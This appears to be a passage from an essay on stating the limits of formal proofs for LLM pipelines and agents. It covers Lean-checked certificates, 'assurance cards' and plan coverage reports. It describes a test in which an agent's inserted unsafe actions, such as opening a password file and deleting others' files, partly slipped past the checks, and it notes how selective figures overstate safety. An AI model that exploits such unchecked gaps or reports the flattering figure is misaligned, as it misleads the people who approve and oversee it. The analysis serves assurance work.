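If the list of assumptions came from the proof itself, nobody could leave one out by accident. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) partly achieves this. Its certificates cover the calculations around a language model's answer, such as whether the share of contradicted claims in it stays below a threshold, but don't try to prove that the answer is true.

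The proofs are in Lean, which has a command that prints every axiom a proof depends on, including the placeholder that marks an unfinished proof. Koomullil sorts these axioms into four tiers: Lean's own foundations, standard mathematics that nobody has yet formalised in a suitable form, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by people or machine-learning systems. The five axioms in the last tier can never become theorems. One of them is that a language model judges correctly whether a source contradicts a claim. For each of the five, he sets out what evidence a company should keep, which inputs the evidence covers, and when to repeat the evaluation. He says the evaluation of contradiction judgements should be repeated every month and whenever the language model or the documents change.

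Lean's list of axioms is close to what a plan-level statement needs. It includes every axiom the proof used, but it can omit assumptions that aren't axioms. Of the 46 results Koomullil audited, 17 depend on no axioms, including all the certificates for agents' actions. Those certificates make many assumptions in their definitions, such as what counts as the user's file and whether the recorded state is the real one. Ranking certificates by how few axioms they list would put the agent certificates at the top. Koomullil warns against this, and explains that a proof without axioms shows that Lean checked the property correctly, not that the property is the right one.

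When an answer consists of several weighted claims, his term *residue* means the heaviest set of claims that passes every check, which the system sends to the user. The term is easy to misread as the part left unproved. In his medical example, an answer has five claims with a total weight of 8. The system removes the claim that the patient's allergy check is clear because the source documents contradict it, the recommended drug because it depends on the allergy check, and a follow-up schedule because it lacks support. The residue consists of the diagnosis and the dose frequency, with a total weight of 4.

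So the doctor learns how often to give a drug that the answer no longer names. A rule against stating the frequency without the drug would prevent this, but the theorem that covers the remaining claims doesn't allow such a rule. It requires that removing a claim never breaks a rule, and removing the drug would break this one. The certified parts of an answer can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't see the parts that failed.

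Koomullil proposes an *assurance card* for each answer or action, with 30 fields and one of four verdicts: certified, partial, residue or abstain. One field lists dropped claims and another lists unverified layers of the system. He has written the card's format in Lean but not yet compiled it. The format includes a consistency check that allows the verdict "certified" only if, among other conditions, the list of unverified layers is empty and no claim is contradicted. The check doesn't cover the share of claims with unknown support or the expiry date, so an expired card for an answer with no support at all could be marked "certified" and still pass. Koomullil leaves those fields to each customer's acceptance policy. That division of labour is sensible, but "certified" is a poor name for a verdict that doesn't depend on them.

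The check also does not establish that either list is complete. In his medical example, the card's list of unverified layers is empty, even though the verdict depends on a language model's judgement about contradictions. The certificate behind the card records that dependence, but the card identifies the certificate only by a hash.

Another of his examples closely resembles the drafts agent. An agent proposes deleting nine old notes, and the system blocks two of the deletions because of who owns the files. The card lists those two. From it, the user can learn what the agent left undone, but not what remained unproved about the seven files it deleted, such as whether anybody had a synchronised copy.

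Koomullil's own test shows how much depends on the choice of denominator. He inserted 18 unsafe actions into an agent's runs, including attempts to open a password file and to delete other people's files. The system blocked 12. Five of the other six were deletions within the task's limit of five, and one moved a recently edited file in a task with no rule about that. All of these descriptions are true:

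- It blocked 12 of 12 actions that broke a rule (100%).
- It blocked 12 of 13 actions aimed at something the rules were meant to protect (92%).
- It blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions (67%).

Before the test, Koomullil set a target of 95% of all unsafe actions, and he reports that he missed it. The 100% figure would be the most useful for marketing, and it is the only one of the three figures that the theorem guarantees.

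*PerMIT* (2026), which concerns the long-term memory of agents, takes a simpler approach. It has a guide before the first theorem that directs readers to a ledger of assumptions, an index of attacks and limitations, and an account of where the Lean model differs from the paper. Readers have to request the Lean code, so they can't immediately check the ledger against the proofs.

### Coverage reports

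A tool can also leave out a figure that its evidence doesn't support. The documentation for auditable's *PRE* describes a program that checks an agent's plan for doubtful patterns before any step runs, such as a step that changes something no earlier step has read, or a value that may go out of date and isn't checked again before an important action uses it. The program issues only warnings. According to the documentation, a warning marks something worth a second look and doesn't predict a failure.

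A coverage report accompanies the warnings. It gives the share of the evidence that somebody has observed rather than declared, which is zero for a plan that hasn't run. It also shows which reads and writes name what they touch, and where the plan rechecks a value before using it. The program leaves its field for one kind of risk score empty, and would stop with an error if the scoring code ever returned a score for a plan that hasn't run.

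For the drafts plan, auditable could warn that the owners come from a single listing and that nothing rereads them before the deletions. The plan therefore assumes that ownership doesn't change in between, and nobody agreed to take responsibility for that assumption. But the warning appears only if the plan's author has marked ownership as something that may change. The laptop won't appear, because the report covers only what the plan declares. A "coverage report" with no gaps would mean only that the declarations are fully covered, and it would be wise to make that clear in the report's name.

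### Objections to strict wording

Almost nobody reads disclaimers. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Companies that buy agents may read more carefully than people who buy software at home, but it would be rash to count on it.

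The limits can be written into the claim itself instead of a separate notice. Someone who reads only "the agent deletes only the user's own files" will probably form a narrower belief than someone who reads only "safe", but this is a conjecture until somebody tests it on the people who approve agents. Software could also check some of the limits. Koomullil's sample policies allow a system for creative writing to accept up to five unverified gaps and a system for agents' actions to accept none. Software can enforce these policies on every card, but it will accept a card that wrongly lists no gaps.

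*Long qualifications bury a useful result.* The statement for plan D-7 is more than 300 words long, and a card with 30 fields is worse. Somebody who has to approve 50 plans a day won't read either. They need a short version that keeps the main conditions and the worst known hazard:

> If the tools do only what their contracts declare, the agent has no other way to act, and nobody else changes the folder meanwhile, then plan D-7 deletes only the user's own drafts and emails only the team. Even then, colleagues who synchronise the folder can lose files.

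This wording is long, but it fits in an approval window. The window can link to the full statement for the person who signs off the tools, and many plans can share the parts about contracts and isolation. The seL4 developers' list of assumptions shows that even a large proof can have a readable summary. Nobody seems to have measured whether busy approvers would act on the last clause, either.

*Strict wording discourages verification.* A company that pays for a proof and then advertises "obeys two rules" may lose customers to one that proved nothing and advertises "safe". Careful companies can't fix this by themselves. A shared scale might help, since a competitor without a proof couldn't claim even grade 1, and a company that tested its tools could claim a higher grade than one that hadn't. That is a conjecture about how buyers would behave. The only evidence against this objection is a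 few examples. The seL4 project, for instance, has continued for more than 15 years while publishing an assumption that it knows to be false, but nobody knows how it would have done with bolder claims.

Loose wording does harm that may fall on others rather than on the company that uses it. If agents described as "proved safe" delete people's work, buyers will have less reason to believe the next proof, even a good one.

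Publishing a list of uncovered hazards can sometimes help attackers. After Koomullil's test, his log recorded exactly which rules were missing, which is as useful to somebody planning an attack as to the person who has to write the rules. This is no reason to withhold hazards that involve no attacker. Colleagues need to know that the clean-up deletes their synchronised copies, and keeping it secret protects nobody. For other hazards, a company could publish the kind of gap ("we did not monitor the network") and show the details only to customers and auditors. Security engineers have long argued that a design shouldn't depend on secrecy, and Ciliberto and colleagues rely on this when they let both parties inspect the Airlock. But that argument is about how a mechanism works, not its unrepaired flaws, so it supports publishing the vocabulary and the policy more than publishing every known hazard.

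One objection is that a written list of hazards invites lawsuits, because it shows that the company knew about a hazard and could count against it if the company did nothing. However, Charter Technologies sued over a claim it considered too strong, not over a disclosed limitation. One lawsuit that never reached judgment is weak evidence, and the law differs between countries. The safest list includes an action for each hazard. For the laptop, that could be as simple as emailing everybody who uses the folder a day before the agent runs.
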